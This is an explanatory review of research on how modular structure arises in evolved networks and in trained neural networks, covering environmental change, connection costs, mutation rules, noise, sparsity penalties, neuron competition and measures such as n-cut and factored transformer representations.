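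Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018) found that modular solutions were rare in this problem and that whether they appeared depended on the search settings.

Alternating patterns also failed to produce modularity in simulations of hosts and parasites. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), the target switched back and forth between two patterns. Modularity did not evolve for any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. According to the paper, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model differed in that its networks had to be able to produce both patterns at the same stage of evolution, its genes had discrete rather than continuous levels of activity, and its disturbances came from the environment rather than from mutations. The study is therefore not a direct replication, but it shows that alternating between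 two targets isn't enough by itself to produce modularity.

### How often the environment changes

Michael Deem and colleagues developed a theory in which modularity depends on how fast the environment changes. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2007), Sun and Deem found that modularity rose with the speed and severity of change in a population whose members could exchange genetic material. The faster search that Lorenz and colleagues described often misses the best solution, but this trade-off is more useful when there is less time to search.

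An invented example shows how the rate of change can decide which design is better. Suppose that a modular system can reach only 90% of the maximum fitness but approaches that level with a time constant of 10 generations, meaning that it covers about 63% of the remaining distance in that time. A monolithic system can reach 100%, but its time constant is 100 generations. Each change in the environment sets both back to zero. Their average fitness between changes is then:

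| Generations between changes | Modular | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 100 | 81% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 99% |

The modular system has the higher average fitness if changes come more often than about every 910 generations. But selection doesn't automatically favour the higher average, because fast adaptation is an advantage only if the systems compete soon after a change. With 1,000 generations between changes, the monolithic system is fitter from about generation 230 onwards, so it may drive the modular system to extinction before the next change if the two compete late in each period.

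Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009), in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated populations of networks living in different places. Each place had its own goal, but all the goals shared the same subgoals. Without extinctions, the networks became highly specialised for their own location and were non-modular. Modular networks evolved when local populations occasionally died out and migrants recolonised the empty places. The goal in each place stayed the same, but migrants faced a new one, and those that adapted faster probably had a better chance of settling there.

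But faster change doesn't necessarily keep increasing modularity. If the environment changes before even a modular system can adapt, that system's faster adaptation brings little benefit. In the linear model with slightly different modules, the system also needed enough time between switches to move from one solution to the other.

Comparisons between living things broadly fit the theory. Bacteria that live inside other cells, where conditions are relatively constant, tend to have less modular metabolic networks than bacteria in varied environments such as soil. John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity*, which summarises a chapter of Alon's textbook, contrasts bacterial swimming with the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in every cell. Different bacteria have to swim towards or away from different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement.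 The ribosome's task hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the simulations, because the organisms compared rarely differ only in how much their environments change. Bacteria that live inside cells have usually lost many genes and get many nutrients directly from their hosts, which could make their metabolic networks less modular even if changing goals played no part.

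## Why a search would settle on a modular solution when the goal stays fixed

The digit adder's task never changes, so a network gains nothing from readapting quickly. Training can turn an undivided adder into one with separate readers only if the fifth premise holds under a fixed goal, meaning that searches end with modular networks because those are easier to find. But modular networks make up a tiny share of all possible networks.

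### How rare modular networks are

Suppose a network consists of *n* equal groups of neurons, and any neuron may influence any neuron, including itself. Only 1/*n* of the possible connections lie inside a group. The other connections, a share of 1 − 1/*n*, must have strengths close to zero for the groups to be modules. That is half of all possible connections for two modules, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

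A network of 20 neurons has 400 possible connections. If it is divided into five modules of four neurons, 320 of those connections run between modules. Suppose a random connection has a one-in-ten chance of being weak enough to ignore. The probability that all 320 are weak is then 10⁻³²⁰. There are about 2.5 billion ways to divide 20 neurons into five groups of four, so the probability that a random network is modular under any of these divisions is still below 10⁻³¹⁰.

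Let *m* be the share of settings that are modular, pₘ the share of modular settings that work, and pₒ the share of other settings that work. When a blind search finds its first working network, the odds that it is modular are

m pₘ / ((1 − m) pₒ).

If working networks are easier to find among modular ones, that raises only pₘ, the fraction of modular networks that work. It doesn't raise *m*, the fraction of all networks that are modular. Suppose every modular network worked, and other networks worked only once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tries, which is the chance of opening a lock with 64 switches by a random guess. The odds of finding a modular network first would still be worse than 1 in 10²⁹⁰. The search time depends on pₘ alone only when a designer builds the division into the network, which makes *m* equal to 1.

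Even when a task factorises perfectly, almost all of its solutions can be non-modular. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) studies a system of two layers, each a matrix, that together must carry out a given transformation. Suppose the task is to return two inputs unchanged. A modular system passes each input straight through. A non-modular one could compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in the first layer, then recover x₁ as half their sum and x₂ as half their difference. Any first layer that loses no information will work if the second layer undoes it. Exactly modular solutions have measure zero among all these solutions, so a solution picked at random is modular with probability zero.

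Something therefore has to push the search towards the modular region. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and ease of search is the cause in only some of them.

### Lineages that improve sooner

Evolution could favour modular designs because they improve faster. Suppose one organism in a thousand is modular, and its faster progress gives its descendants 5% more offspring per generation than the others while the whole population is still adapting. Modular organisms then make up 12% of the population after 100 generations and 95% after 200. In this example, modularity spreads because it makes the search easier, even though the goal is fixed.

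But the advantage has to last a long time. If the other organisms catch up after 50 generations, the modular share is only about 1%. The example also assumes that a modular organism exists at the start, but a thousand random networks of the kind described above would almost certainly include none. And once all the organisms have solved the task, modularity can disappear, as it did in the fixed-goal simulations of Kashtan and colleagues.

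Clune and colleagues raise the related objection that being able to adapt quickly helps only in the long term, so selection for it is at best indirect and may be too weak to explain why organisms are so modular.

### Races between pathways

Gradient descent usually trains a single network rather than a population of competing networks. Parts of that network can still compete, because once one part has removed the error, no error is left to train the others.

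Suppose two pathways, A and B, can each produce the correct output, which is 1. Each pathway multiplies its input by two weights of equal size *w*, so it contributes *w*² to the output. Gradient descent then changes each weight at a rate

r × w × (remaining error),

where *r* is the pathway's learning speed. Growth is proportional to *w*, so it compounds. If A learns twice as fast as B and all weights start at 0.001, A's weights grow about a thousandfold before the error disappears, while B's grow only 32-fold. A ends up supplying 99.9% of the output. If the weights start at 0.5, A supplies only 61%, because both pathways begin close to the answer.

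Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed such races in gated deep linear networks. Each pathway in these networks only multiplies and adds, but gates switch pathways on and off for different examples, so the whole network can compute nonlinear functions. In their main task, an input arrives through one of *M* channels and the answer leaves through one of *M* others, so there are *M*² possible routes, all requiring the same underlying transformation. The network could give each route its own hidden pathway or send several routes through a shared one.

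If *P* routes share a hidden pathway, its weights learn at a speed proportional to P/M², and the weights before and after it learn at a speed proportional to √P/M². With ten channels on each side, a hidden layer shared by all 100 routes learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated one with the same weights and error, and the layers around it learn ten times as fast. Because the shared pathway is trained on more routes, it learns the task before the dedicated pathways do.

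Saxe and colleagues confirmed the main predictions on photographs and handwritten digits, with altered inputs and outputs for the different channels. Networks trained on about 40% of the routes did almost as well on the remaining routes as on the trained ones, but only when the weights started small. With large starting weights, the networks learned only the trained routes.

In these networks, speed does decide which solution emerges, much as the fifth premise says. But the solution learned fastest is the one that shares the most, which isn't necessarily the one with the most separate modules. In the earlier example of a network that computes both the sum and the product of two digits, selection by learning speed should favour one digit reader that serves both tasks over a separate reader for each. Saxe and colleagues also specified the gates in advance, so their networks didn't have to discover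 which inputs belonged to which channel.

Ordinary networks have no such gates, but many use ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and so switch on and off like gates. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) used this similarity to analyse ReLU networks in *Make Haste Slowly*. In one of their tasks, which has four examples, the network can either separate the positive examples from the negative ones with a flat boundary, with a margin of Δ on each side, or treat each example separately. At every margin they tested, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever solution is learned faster. The flat boundary is faster only when Δ is above √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that, the network learns the more complicated solution, although the simpler one would also work.

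The second task tests modularity more directly. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, and must list the item's properties. Some properties are the same in all contexts, while others apply in only one. A strictly modular network would have one pathway for the shared properties and one for each context. The ReLU network instead behaved as if it had pathways that were each active in two of the three contexts. Each of these pathways also produced answers from the wrong context, and the other pathways learned to cancel those errors.

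Jarvis and colleagues found that networks reuse pathways across contexts because this reduces the loss fastest. A pathway active in two contexts learns from twice as many examples as one active in only one, which is probably why it learns faster. Networks reused units more when the researchers added contexts and hidden layers. Differences in learning speed can therefore lead training away from strict modularity, even when the task has an obvious modular solution.

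### Solutions that tolerate changes

Another possibility is that modular solutions take up more of the parameter space than their rarity suggests. If many small changes leave a solution working, a search is more likely to land near it. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the shape of the loss affects learning, measures this with the volume V(ε) of the settings around a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

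V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ,

where λ is called the learning coefficient. In the simplest case, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. Suppose one solution depends on ten parameters and another on eight, so λ is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. At ε = 0.001, the second then has about a thousand times the volume, if the two are otherwise alike.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that modular networks should tend to have a lower λ. They call a direction free if moving along it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Free directions can interfere with one another. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero, changing either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged but changing both raises it, so two apparently free directions count as only one. Free directions in modules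 that don't interact cannot interfere, so the network's total is the sum of the modules' counts. If modules interact through a few variables, only the free directions that leave those variables unchanged are sure to add to the total.

This argument has a large gap, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. It counts free directions only among settings where the connections between modules keep their present values. Those connections are what make modular networks rare, and a dense network may have free directions that involve changing them. Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that modularity is associated with more free directions when all else is equal, and they add that real networks may have no modular solutions with low loss.

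The two-layer system that returns its inputs unchanged has eight parameters when there are two inputs. Every solution has four free directions, because the second layer can compensate for changes to all four numbers in the first. So λ is 2 for modular and non-modular solutions alike. Rotating the signals between the layers turns a modular solution into a mixed one without changing the shape of the loss around it, so both tolerate random changes equally well. Networks with nonlinear units generally lack this symmetry, and the argument for modularity may work better for them.

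The 2022 project included a similar theory. Its members proposed testing it by training networks to zero loss, changing the weights slightly, and comparing how fast the loss rises in modular and non-modular solutions. They reported that modular solutions seemed more tolerant of these changes in simple networks trained on the retina task, but they gave no figures and asked others to repeat the test.

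If the volume argument is right, modular solutions are easier to find because a blind search lands in large regions more often than in small ones. This advantage does not depend on searching the parts separately. Modular solutions must take up more space in total, however, and they might not do so even if each one is broad, because non-modular solutions could be far more numerous. Singular learning theory describes idealised Bayesian learners, which weigh all parameter settings at once, and it is less clear how well it describes gradient descent.

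### A price on connections

A search may also settle on a modular solution because connections have drawbacks. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and signals take longer to travel through long ones. Clune and colleagues tested whether such drawbacks are enough to produce modularity when the goal never changes.

They evolved networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task, always asking whether there was an object on both sides. In one group of 50 runs, they selected networks only for correct answers. In the other, they also selected for low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the neurons placed to minimise this sum. Correct answers mattered more, since the cost influenced selection only a quarter of the time. They then took networks that had reached a perfect score and changed the goal once, from "both sides" to "either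 side" or the reverse.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Images classified correctly (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a unit that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

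The third and fourth rows matter because a high Q alone doesn't imply a division of labour. In more than half of the runs with a connection cost, the modules matched the two sides of the retina, although the search was given no information about the sides. This is good evidence for emergence, the strongest of the three claims.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including many that were high-cost and non-modular, which helps explain why selecting only for correct answers didn't produce modules. But nearly all of the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular, so selecting for low cost as well moved the populations towards networks where modular solutions are common.

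The networks became modular because connections were penalised, not because modularity made the search easier. Fast adaptation was a by-product, and it may be partly due to small size, because the networks that evolved under the penalty had fewer neurons and connections to adjust. The penalty also stayed in place after the goal changed, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of modularity on adaptation from the effect of having fewer connections.

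Some of the modularity has little to do with the task. When the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina, a connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the original task. Random networks with low connection costs also tended to be more modular than those with high ones. But the result didn't depend on having the left and right inputs in separate places. Q was still 0.35 when Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the inputs, and basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

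A cost on the number of connections will not always favour modules, however. In the logic-circuit experiment described earlier, the modular and non-modular circuits for the fixed goal need the same number of two-input gates, so they have about the same number of connections. Only a cost based on connection length could clearly favour one circuit over the other.

Earlier work had raised doubts about whether connection costs produce modules in general. One study had found more modularity when it penalised long connections in networks that learned during their lifetimes, but others could not reproduce this with different learning methods. Another group has since found that a connection cost also produces modularity in simulated chip design. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to modules within modules. Its networks became both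 modular and hierarchical with a connection cost, but didn't evolve a hierarchy without one, even for hierarchical tasks. The hierarchy made them adapt faster, even after accounting for their modularity.

This explains modularity in living things only to the extent that extra connections put them at a disadvantage. The evidence for such a disadvantage is strongest for brains and blood vessels. It is less obvious for genes, which influence one another through molecules that diffuse around the cell. Clune and colleagues suggest some possibilities, such as the limited space on a stretch of DNA for proteins to attach, but say these need further research.

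### Mutations that multiply

Evolution can also produce modular systems without a penalty on connections, depending on how mutations change the connections' strength. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues call this a sum rule and compare it with a product rule, which multiplies the strength by a random number.

They consider the product rule more realistic because a mutation in a protein typically adds to or subtracts from the energy with which the protein binds to something else. Binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so the effects of several mutations on binding strength roughly multiply.

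The simplest example has two connections, *x* and *y*, and the fitness −(x + y − 1)², so every point on the line x + y = 1 is a perfect solution. The population reaches this line under both rules, but it spreads out along the line under the sum rule and gathers near one of the two points where the line crosses an axis under the product rule. Near those points, either *x* or *y* is close to zero, and multiplying a small number usually gives another small number. A mutation that may change a connection of 0.5 by 0.1 would change a connection of 0.005 by only 0.001, so lineages that drift near one of these points tend to stay there.

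Many product rules also tend to shrink connections. If a mutation is equally likely to multiply a connection by 0.5 or by 1.5, one of each leaves it at 75% of its original strength, and five of each leave it at 24%. But Friedlander and colleagues got similar results with a rule that is equally likely to strengthen or weaken a connection, so the results don't depend on shrinking.

In the two-layer system, the product rule gives each layer as many near-zero connections as the task allows. If the task has four inputs and four outputs, and every input affects every output, then 12 of the 32 connections can be zero, and the result is sparse but not modular. If each input affects only its own output, 24 can be zero, and the remaining eight form four separate channels. Under the sum rule, populations also reached the highest possible fitness on this task, but their layers mixed the inputs and then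 separated them again.

Populations therefore solve the task under both rules, but then drift towards different solutions. This difference comes from the direction of mutation, not from modular systems being easier to search. Selection must be loose enough for a population to leave a non-modular solution it has found. The model's layers are also linear, and the results above are for tasks whose parts are already separate in the inputs and outputs. Still, the product rule needs neither a changing goal nor a penalty, and it applies to any organism whose mutations work this way.

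### Noise that grows with activity

A modular network has an advantage if its neurons are subject to certain kinds of noise. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on four unrelated problems at once. Each of the four outputs depended on only one of the four inputs, so the ideal network had four separate channels.

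Without noise, ordinary gradient descent found solutions that mixed the channels. Adding noise of constant size to every unit made no difference. But when the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, the connections separated cleanly into four groups. This happened with both Poisson noise, whose variance is proportional to activity, and multiplicative noise, whose variance is proportional to the square of activity.

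In a network with one hidden layer, the average squared error that noise adds to the output is proportional to

the sum over all hidden units of (sum of squared outgoing weights) × |activity|^α,

where α is 0 for constant noise, 1 for Poisson noise and 2 for multiplicative noise. A small linear network shows what this implies. Suppose that it has to return two inputs, only one of which is on at a time, with a value of 1. A modular hidden layer copies the inputs. A mixed one turns them by 45 degrees, so that both units have an activity of about 0.71, and the output layer turns them back.

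| Noise | Error in the modular network | Error in the mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

Only Poisson noise makes mixing worse in this case. Qian and colleagues found the same in simulations, where linear networks with inputs that were on one at a time became modular with Poisson noise but not with multiplicative noise. Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse, but in the experiments they became modular with both kinds of noise. This may be partly because a mixed network relies on unwanted signals cancelling exactly, and noise disrupts the cancellation.

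The modular solution is more robust to noise and so makes smaller errors, which moves gradient descent towards it, whether or not it is easier to find. But when Qian and colleagues increased the noise in small networks, the modules became clearer and performance got worse. They therefore replaced the noise with a penalty on the product of squared activity and squared outgoing weights, which had the same effect on the connections. A standard penalty on squared weights didn't produce modules.

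With the penalty, the search could also find modules that were not visible in the inputs. In one test, the network had to mix two of the inputs before applying the four functions. It mixed them in the first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When the mixing had to come after the functions, the network did it in the last layer.

But the number of examples a network needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of separate problems. Qian and colleagues explain that the network has to learn that each output doesn't depend on the irrelevant inputs, which takes several examples close together in a space with as many dimensions as there are inputs. If a function of one input takes ten examples, their estimate for *D* inputs grows roughly as *D* × 10^D, which is 40,000 for four inputs and 800 million for eight. A learner that already knew how the problems were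 divided could learn from about ten.

This is a difficulty for the part of the 2022 hypothesis that concerns data. Modular networks may need far fewer examples, but a network that has to discover the modules uses those extra examples to find them, so it needs fewer only on later tasks that divide the same way. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution may have already done this discovery for animals, whose brains have much of their modular structure early in life.

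### Penalties that remove weights

Machine-learning researchers often penalise large weights to prevent over-fitting, and the form of the penalty affects how modular the network becomes. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so its pull towards zero weakens as a weight shrinks. The pull on a weight of 0.01 is a hundredth of the pull on a weight of 1. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values and pulls equally hard at every size, which drives weights that contribute little to zero. This makes it close to the connection cost that Clune and colleagues used.

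In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from the same two numbers. They then silenced one weight at a time to see which of the five results it affected, and scored each layer by how far its important weights served one task rather than several.

With no penalty, the median scores for the three layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. A strong L1 penalty raised the score of the deepest layer to 0.88, while the first layer remained much less specialised. A penalty on the square roots of the weights, which favours zeros even more, had a similar effect, but an L2 penalty had a much smaller one. The tasks need the same two numbers, so it makes sense for them to share the early layers and for the later layers to specialise.

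They also tested whether the specialised weights were enough for each task on their own. For each task, they kept only the most important quarter of the weights, or fewer in the sparser networks, and switched off the rest. Networks trained with a strong L1 penalty still performed that task almost as well as the full network, but did worse on the others. Without a penalty, performance on the chosen task was only partly preserved. The same approach worked on pairs of MNIST digits and in a small transformer.

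But sparse connections don't always form modules. In a simple linear network, Qian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty produced few connections but no separate channels. The two studies used different networks, and Shi and colleagues looked at which tasks each weight affects, whereas Qian and colleagues looked at whether the connections form groups. In both, the pressure toward sparse connections came from the penalty. Networks without a penalty could also learn the tasks, so the modular solutions weren't the only ones that training could find.

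### Groups that compete for inputs

A more direct method is to make groups of neurons compete. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided layers of an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stayed active and learned from the classification error.

This kind of competition can easily end with one group doing all the work as a single module. A group that responds slightly more strongly receives more images, learns more from them and then responds more strongly still. The same kind of race occurs between the pathways in a gated network. Rossigneux and Haroun prevented this outcome by adding two terms to the loss, one that rewards a clear choice of group for each image and one that rewards using all groups equally often.

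The groups then specialised in recognisable categories, such as dogs or vehicles, although the rule that chose them never used the image labels. Classes from the same broad category went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

The designers drew the boundaries between the groups, at least roughly, before training. (In one version, the groups could also compete for neurons within a fixed total.) The division of labour emerged during training, driven by the extra terms in the loss. Boundaries alone are not enough to produce it. An earlier method penalised connections between preset groups, which concentrated the weights inside them but reduced accuracy and didn't reliably make the groups more specialised.

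Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same two extra loss terms but kept all groups active. These groups specialised too, but they came to depend on one another and did not work when the others were switched off.

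## Whether trained networks turn out modular on factorisable tasks

Most neural networks train without a connection cost, special noise or groups that compete for inputs. One member of the 2022 project still predicted that very large networks would be modular and tiny ones monolithic, because a large network has too many interactions to tune.

A proper test would train networks of many sizes the same way on one factorisable task and measure how modular each becomes. It would also need a comparison task that doesn't factorise, because large networks might become modular whatever they learn. The project asked others to check the prediction but suggested pairing larger networks with harder image tasks, which would mix the effect of size with that of the task. Nobody seems to have published the full test.

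The closest evidence goes against the prediction that larger networks will be more modular. Béna and Goodman varied the number of neurons in their two-module networks and found that small modules specialised more than large ones. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if they were too small to recognise both digits alone. In a larger network, each module has enough neurons to do the whole task. However, Béna and Goodman set the boundary between the modules in advance, so their result concerns how modules divide the work, not whether the wiring divides by itself. Bullinaria's evolved networks don't support the prediction either, since with cross-entropy they became non-modular at every size.

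### Clusters in the weights

The belief that large networks are modular rested partly on *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, by Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021). They ignored the signs of a network's weights, used an algorithm to sort its neurons into 12 groups, and calculated what share of each group's connection strength leads to other groups. The sum of these shares is called the n-cut, and a low n-cut means the network divides well. If the groups are equal and the network has no structure, 11/12 of each group's connection strength leaves it, so the n-cut is 11. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored slightly lower, between 10.2 and 10.4, because the algorithm looks for a division with a low n-cut.

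Training lowered the n-cut in most cases. But a mixture of a few strong weights and many weak ones can lower it by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. By this stricter standard, only some networks were modular. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, made networks more modular.

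One of their experiments closely resembles the digit adder. Each image contained two narrow MNIST digits side by side. In one version the digits were chosen at random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. If factorisation produces modularity, the adding networks should be more modular. They were more modular when each network was compared with shuffled copies of itself, but their n-cut was no lower than that of the other networks. When convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, received the two digits through separate input channels, the adding networks were somewhat more modular by both measures. This is weak evidence that modularity emerges. Many of the networks had also been pruned, which removed 90% of their weights and itself favours sparse connections.

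Filan and colleagues also examined six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. All six were more clusterable than about 99 in 100 of their shuffled copies. This may not support the prediction about size, though. One of the six was VGG-16, a network with 16 layers, and Filan and colleagues had trained their own version of it on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller photographs. That version was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled copies. Since the two have similar architectures, the difference probably has more to do with the data and the training than with size.

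The results can also depend on how modularity is measured. Members of the 2022 project reported that, according to Filan, a repeat of the experiments with a different measure had found no more modularity than expected by chance. In their own work, they had also found that a measure based on weights and one based on derivatives could give opposite results for the same network.

Measures of modularity based on weights can mislead. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input from its own group and one output to another group, both with a weight of 1. Half of its connection strength leaves the group. Multiplying the input weight and the neuron's threshold by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 doesn't change what the network computes, but it reduces the share leaving the group to about 1%.

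In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters in a network's weights do separate jobs. They switched off the neurons of one cluster in one layer at a time, measured how much the network's performance fell, and compared the result with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The clusters were among the most important groups more often than chance would predict, though the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. Neurons in a cluster were also more likely than those in a random group to respond to the same image features, but they didn't tend to respond to the same class of object. The way the weights cluster is therefore only loosely related to function.

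### Two adders where one would do

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, identified modules by their function instead. They trained a network, froze its weights, and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still perform one part of the task. They treated this set as the module for that part, wherever its weights were in the network. Because the method selects weights rather than neurons, it can separate two computations that pass through the same neurons.

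The first task was to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input naming the operation. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, so nothing forced the network to keep the operations separate. The modules for addition and multiplication overlapped a good deal in the first and last layers but less in between, so there was some specialisation. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

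The second task tested reuse. The network received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, through separate inputs and had to give *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* through separate outputs, again modulo 100. A person would build one adder and use it twice. To make that possible, Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair at a time. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps, so it could have added the pairs one after the other. The table shows each network's accuracy when it kept only some of its weights.

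| Weights kept | Feedforward, *a* + *b* | Feedforward, *c* + *d* | LSTM, *a* + *b* | LSTM, *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything else | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

A random guess is right 1% of the time. Both networks had evidently learned two adders that shared almost nothing. Whether that counts as modular depends on how one divides the task, as it did for the network that computes sums and products. The task has two independent parts if one divides it by output, and the two adders match those parts. But each network learned the same operation twice, which wastes data because the examples that train one adder don't improve the other.

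In the races between pathways, by contrast, shared pathways won, but the researchers had built the gates that send each input to the right pathway. An ordinary network also has to learn the routing, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is the hard part because the same weights must both route the data and transform it. Whether their networks shared weights depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were the same.

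### Learning as if the task were divided

How fast a network's error falls as it gains parameters can also give indirect evidence of modularity. If a method treats all *d* inputs of a smooth function together, its error typically falls in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of parameters. With eight inputs, cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10,000 times as many parameters. But if the function consists of steps that each combine only two numbers, and the method can exploit this, *d* in the exponent is 2 instead of 8, and ten times as many parameters are enough.

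*Precision Machine Learning* (2022) found that dense networks usually follow the second pattern, at least while they are fairly small. Networks with the task's division built into their connections did about as well as dense ones of the same depth. The dense networks had apparently learned some equivalent of the division, although this comparison doesn't show how they represented it internally.

This result concerns the number of parameters, so it is compatible with the exponential growth in training data that Boopathy and colleagues found for monolithic networks. A dense network may be able to represent a modular solution but still need a great many examples to find it.

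### Ten dimensions or 242

The best evidence that training finds the parts of a factorisable task comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They looked at how a network stores what it has inferred, which they could predict exactly because they designed the data.

In the digit adder, representing uncertainty about one digit takes nine numbers, because the ten probabilities add up to 1. A joint representation of two digits holds a probability for each of the 100 pairs, which takes 99 numbers. A factored representation takes nine numbers for each digit, or 18 in all. If the digits are independent, the factored representation loses no information, because the probability of any pair is the product of the two digits' separate probabilities.

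Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. Three of the processes emitted one of three symbols at each step and two emitted one of four. Each combination of the five had its own arbitrary number, so the transformer saw one of 432 numbers and had no indication that it stood for five separate symbols. An ideal predictor keeps track of the state of every process. Each state takes three numbers, of which two can vary freely, so the requirements are

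- 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions for the joint representation,
- 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions for the factored one.

The factored representation is exact if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that each new token updates the network's information about every process separately. In symbols, the update for token *x* must have the form

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T₅(x),

where Tᵢ(x) is the update for process *i* and ⊗ combines the separate updates into one for the joint state. If the predictor starts with independent beliefs about the processes, such updates keep them independent. The processes may still influence one another through the symbols they emit.

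To see which representation the transformers used, Shai and colleagues recorded the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer and counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of their variation. A factored representation would need 10 and a joint one 135 (the other 107 of its 242 dimensions vary very little). The networks needed about 100 before training and 11 after.

Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results to the main network, which had only 120, too few for the full joint representation. This suggests that lack of room did not force the main network to factor. The directions used for different processes were nearly at right angles to one another. The representations overlapped little, taking up 14 dimensions in total when measured one process at a time and 12 when measured together. The division was already visible in the network's first step, which turns each token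 into a list of numbers. The transformers also learned a factored representation when Shai and colleagues arranged the processes in a chain, so that each depended on the ones before it but conditional independence still held.

They then changed the task so that a factored representation would lose information. With probability ε, a random token replaced the real one, and nothing in the transformer's input marked the replacement. In a smaller example, suppose there are two hidden bits, every combination is equally likely, and the token states both bits. If ε is 0.2 and the token is "1, 1", the probability that both bits are 1 is 85%, and the probability for each bit separately is 90%. A factored representation keeps only the two 90% figures, so it would put the probability of both at 81%. It loses the information that the token's two bits are either both real or both random.

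At every noise level, the transformers first shrank their representation to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With little noise they stayed there, but with more noise they later expanded into extra dimensions and made better predictions. So they could learn the correlations, but they learned the factored version first. Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias, a built-in tendency toward one kind of solution. Part of the explanation may simply be that gradient descent tends to start with whatever reduces the loss most, and in the example, knowing each bit separately gives most of the useful information.

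These were small transformers, mostly given sequences of eight tokens, and the processes were artificial. Recurrent networks gave less clear results. Simple ones with few dimensions matched the transformers, but wider ones spread their activity over more dimensions, which we wouldn't expect if size alone favoured modularity.

### Modules that don't consist of neurons

The factored representations in these transformers are directions in the network's activity, and a single neuron can contribute to several of them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that researchers have often declared networks non-modular because they looked only at neurons. Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity, each less strict than the one before.

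At the unit level, two computations use different neurons. At the orthogonal level, they may share neurons, but rotating the coordinates separates them. A layer with one neuron for x₁ + x₂ and another for x₁ − x₂ is modular in this sense, because rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees recovers the two inputs. At the linear level, separating the computations may also require stretching or slanting the coordinates. If one neuron carries x₁ and the other x₁ + x₂, no rotation separates the inputs, but subtracting the first from the second does.

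To test whether a separation is real, Saha and colleagues borrowed the double dissociation from neuroscience, where damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and damage to another part impairs a different one. They removed each part of a network's activity in turn and calculated an index, the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones. The index is zero when there is no dissociation. If removing part A lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing part B lowers it by 40 points on task B and 10 on task A, the index is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

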